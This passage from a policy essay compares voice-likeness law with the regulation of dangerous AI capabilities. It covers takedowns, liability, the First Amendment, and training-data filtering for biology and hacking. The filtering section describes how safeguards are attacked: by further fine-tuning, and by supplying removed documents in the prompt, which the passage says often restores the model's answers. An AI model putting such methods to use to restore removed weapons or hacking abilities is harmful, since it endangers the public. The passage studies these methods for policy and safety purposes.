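California's legislators knew their trigger had this limit, and wrote into the law that models from smaller companies might pose a significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need more legislation. A purpose test could fill part of the gap. China proposed a similar test in draft export controls in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware, but only restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, tools that defenders also need.

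How much a developer must know before the law holds it responsible matters more for weapons than for voices. The NO FAKES Act mostly lets a voice company ignore how customers use its product. If a model could help make a pathogen, waiting for its developer to learn of the danger would be reckless, because the first evidence might be an outbreak. The European and state laws sensibly require large developers to look for the danger themselves.

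Likeness law is easier to enforce because a singer can recognise her own voice and has a strong reason to complain, while an attorney general has many other cases to pursue. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue, so a hospital that lost its records in a cyberattack would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. State penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones may also do little to deter a company that earns billions.

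### What other rules could borrow

People who see likeness law as a precedent can point out that it already applies to tools as well as to their misuse. Tennessee's ELVIS Act covers a model's weights if their main function is to imitate a particular person, even if no one has published an imitation.

No court seems to have applied the Tennessee rule to a model, and older law offers better precedents for banning harmful tools. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime asks member countries to criminalise supplying a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences if the supplier intends it for that use, but exempts authorised testing. The principle that governments can ban a harmful tool therefore didn't come from likeness law. Tennessee's legislators made a narrower contribution by writing a test that can apply to a trained model, even if nobody can interpret how the model works.

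The takedown procedure is more useful. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a hosting site would have to remove an adapter after a valid notice or lose its protection from liability. The RAISE Act has no equivalent, because companies that only host other developers' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. If a foreign company released a dangerous model and ignored New York's attorney general, the state could not use the RAISE Act to make an American site remove the file.

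A takedown rule for dangerous models would need someone other than a right holder to send the notice. A public agency is the obvious choice, but it might call a security researcher's program malware or remove a model for political reasons. A judge should therefore approve each removal, though the file could stay offline for a short emergency period while the judge considered the evidence.

Removing a model with dangerous capabilities would also achieve less than removing a voice model. If 10,000 fans had a singer's adapter and a takedown cut that number to 1,000, the number of fake songs might fall by about nine-tenths. If 10,000 people had a model that could help make a weapon, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. With 1,000 people, it would still be almost 10%. These figures are invented, and they overstate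 the benefit of a takedown, because the people who keep a copy or find another are more likely than average to be dangerous.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Critics can argue that a likeness rule is a poor precedent for governing capabilities that should never be used, because it is designed to let an owner give permission. A singer's consent turns an unlawful adapter into a licensed product, but nobody can consent to biological weapons on the world's behalf. More than 180 countries have joined the 1972 convention that bans them.

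The argument doesn't work for hacking, because companies routinely pay people to break into their systems, and the owner's permission makes the attack lawful. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, argues that open weights can help organisations inspect and secure their own software, AsiaOne reports. As with a voice cloner, the user of a model that can hack chooses the target, and the developer usually can't tell whether the target agreed. A hosted service could ask for proof of permission, such as a code that the user places on the website to be tested, much as some voice services ask the speaker to read a new phrase.

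The second criticism is that likeness law deals with harm to individuals. This is mostly right, though copying a voice can also harm people other than the person copied. When somebody clones a grandson's voice to defraud his grandmother, she loses the money, and a fake recording of a politician can mislead thousands of voters. But in both cases, an identifiable person had their voice copied and can object.

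A catastrophe has no victim who can sue until it happens, and by then compensation may be impossible. The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1986 why liability deters too little when the wrongdoer can't pay for the harm. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue could lose everything and still not cover the $1 billion in damage that California treats as catastrophic. Lovo, a far smaller company, went bankrupt before two voice actors could finish their case against it. Damages are a reasonable main remedy for an unlicensed song, but a rule on weapons capabilities has to prevent the harm.

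The third criticism is the strongest. A purpose test exempts the most capable models, because their developers build them for many uses. The model most useful to a hacker may be one that a company designed to write and repair ordinary software. Under a rule copied from the NO FAKES Act, the company would not be liable unless it advertised the model for crime, while a hobbyist with a much weaker malware generator could be.

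That is a good reason not to rely on a purpose test alone. The EU's ban on sexual images of real people is a better template for general-purpose systems, because it also covers foreseeable misuse when the supplier lacks reasonable safeguards. But such a rule can work only as well as the available safeguards, and when a model's weights are open, those safeguards have to be built into the model itself.

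### Removing dangerous abilities before release

Developers can try to keep an ability out of a model by removing the relevant material from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered text. The filter had two stages:

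1. A program searched each document for technical terms associated with dangerous biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stayed in.
2. A small language model read the rest and decided which ones were really about the unwanted subject.

Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document that failed the first, about 8% of the main training set.

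The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology. When they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on the kind of text that had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps of such training. The filtered models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid one rival safeguard, did not restore the missing knowledge either.

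These results are encouraging, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced graphics cards, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per card per hour. A government or a wealthy group could spend thousands of times more. The models were also small, and the questions tested knowledge related to biological threats, not whether anyone could make a weapon.

Filtering also had a clear weakness, because the filtered models could often answer questions about biology papers when the prompt included the relevant summary. The researchers tested this with 1,000 questions that an AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote from summaries of the papers. Another safeguard, called circuit breaking, helped by disrupting a model's internal processing of harmful subjects. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

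A company that keeps its model on its own servers could use this weakness to control access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could train the model without the dangerous material and let only trusted users connect it to a database containing that material. A vaccine laboratory could then get help that the public could not. If the model's weights were open, anyone who had the material could supply it to the model.

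#### Moonshot's experiment with hacking

Moonshot tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights for by 4 November. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and simulated practice tasks but kept general coding skills. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's own test, in which models tried to exploit real software flaws.

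| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered and released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filtering | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version had gained 57 percentage points over Kimi K3, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. Kimi K3 was itself strong at hacking for an open model. NIST, the American standards agency, found that it outperformed the most capable open model of June 2026.

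This is probably because hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. A model that can find and repair a fault in a program has learned most of what it needs to exploit one. Removing the rest of its hacking ability would probably make the model worse at coding, which few developers would accept.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest aim, because the frontier includes the best closed models and keeps advancing, so a company could meet it while releasing a more dangerous model every few months. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

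#### Why a person is harder to remove

Whether filtering works depends on how easily a user can put back what the developer took out.

| What the developer removes | What could restore it | How well filtering works |
|---|---|---|
| A film star's face, from an image model | A few photographs and a short period of training | Well against users who only type her name |
| A private person's voice, from a voice cloner | A clip lasting a few seconds | Hardly at all |
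| Knowledge of dangerous biology | Relevant documents in the prompt, or extensive further training | Well against modest retraining, badly against supplied documents |
| Skill at hacking | General programming ability supplies much of it | Only partly |

A voice is easy to restore to a model because it contains so little information. ZONOS3-Mini can reproduce one from 192 numbers, whereas training on 305 million tokens of biology text was not enough to undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter. A document in the prompt works somewhat like a voice clip, since in both cases the user supplies what the model lacks. But one clip is enough to make a person appear to say anything, while a summary of a document answers only one question, so somebody trying to make a weapon would need to find many documents and know which ones mattered.

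That filtering failed in voice cloners is therefore a poor reason to reject it for biology. Lawmakers could reasonably require a developer to filter an open model that might otherwise give expert help with biological weapons. The same requirement would reduce the risk from hacking less, and lawmakers should not treat a developer's filtering as proof that a model is safe.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

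Any American law that stops a developer from publishing weights will meet a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedents concern computer programs.

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish his encryption program online, and sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeals judges held that his source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to explain their ideas to one another. They also held that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on publication, because officials could refuse a licence without firm time limits or proper review by a court.

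*Bernstein* supports open weights less strongly than its reputation suggests. The judges stressed that they were not ruling on all software. The appeals court then withdrew the decision to let a larger panel rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

*Universal v. Corley* (2001), in which a magazine posted a DVD-decrypting program, is more useful to governments. Because the law targeted the program's function, the court asked only whether the restriction served a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and did so without burdening much more speech than necessary. The court even upheld an order against knowingly linking to other sites that carried the program.

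Scholars disagree about how the First Amendment applies to AI. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in 2024 that it gives no general right to distribute model weights, partly because people do not read weights as programmers read source code. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it often protects what AI models produce, partly because users have a right to speak with a model's help and to receive information from it. The law professor Peter Salib has argued that such output is not protected speech because no person decides to communicate it.

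Rozenshtein is probably right about the weights themselves. But a developer could also argue that a model is a tool for making speech, like a printing press. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although blank paper is not speech. A ban on image generators would restrict the pictures millions of people can make, whether or not weights count as speech.

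This puts likeness rules in a weaker position than some rules on dangerous abilities. A law against releasing a model that breaks into computers by itself concerns what the model does, as in *Corley*. A likeness rule looks more like a restriction on content, because it depends on whom a picture or recording depicts. Rules on biological abilities fall somewhere between the two, since a model's help may consist entirely of written information. California and New York reduce that difficulty by excluding information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than another AI model.

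Whether a law survives a court challenge also depends on the kind of duty it imposes. A law that required official permission before every release would resemble the licensing system in *Bernstein* and would need clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. California's law mostly requires disclosure, which is easier to defend, but a court could still block it. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. A safety report about measurable risks is easier to justify because it doesn't force a company to take a position on a political controversy.

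### Who would benefit from a property right

Likeness law gives people a right they can license for money, which could favour large companies even if the law works as intended. Suppose a voice service wants licences from 10,000 performers at $1,000 a year each, or $10 million a year in total. A service with ten million customers would pay $1 per customer, while a new company with 10,000 customers would pay $1,000 per customer.

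The NO FAKES Act would also allow exclusive licences, which for a living adult could last up to ten years. A large company could sign the best-known narrators and prevent competitors from offering their voices, even competitors with better consent checks. Performers may want this option, because a buyer will pay more for exclusivity. Congress could limit the harm to competition by capping exclusive licences for cloning tools at much less than ten years, while leaving performers free to sell exclusive rights in a particular film or advertisement.

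Extending property rights to dangerous abilities would be worse. Nobody naturally owns the ability to find flaws in software, so lawmakers would have to choose an owner. If they chose the company that made the software, it could license a few friendly security firms and stop independent researchers from looking for flaws. Something similar happened under the copyright rule on digital locks in 2001, when the recording industry threatened the Princeton professor Edward Felten with legal action over a paper on weaknesses in its music-protection technology. He withdrew the paper from a conference and later published it elsewhere.

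An owner may also sell permission to a dangerous buyer, since the owner collects the fee and strangers suffer the harm. This problem is much smaller for likeness because the person who agrees to a replica usually bears most of its consequences.

Public regulation can also favour large companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and safety teams. California and New York partly avoid this by applying their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and New York charges those developers for the cost of running its system. However, a smaller company can then train an equally dangerous model and owe the public little more than a basic report.
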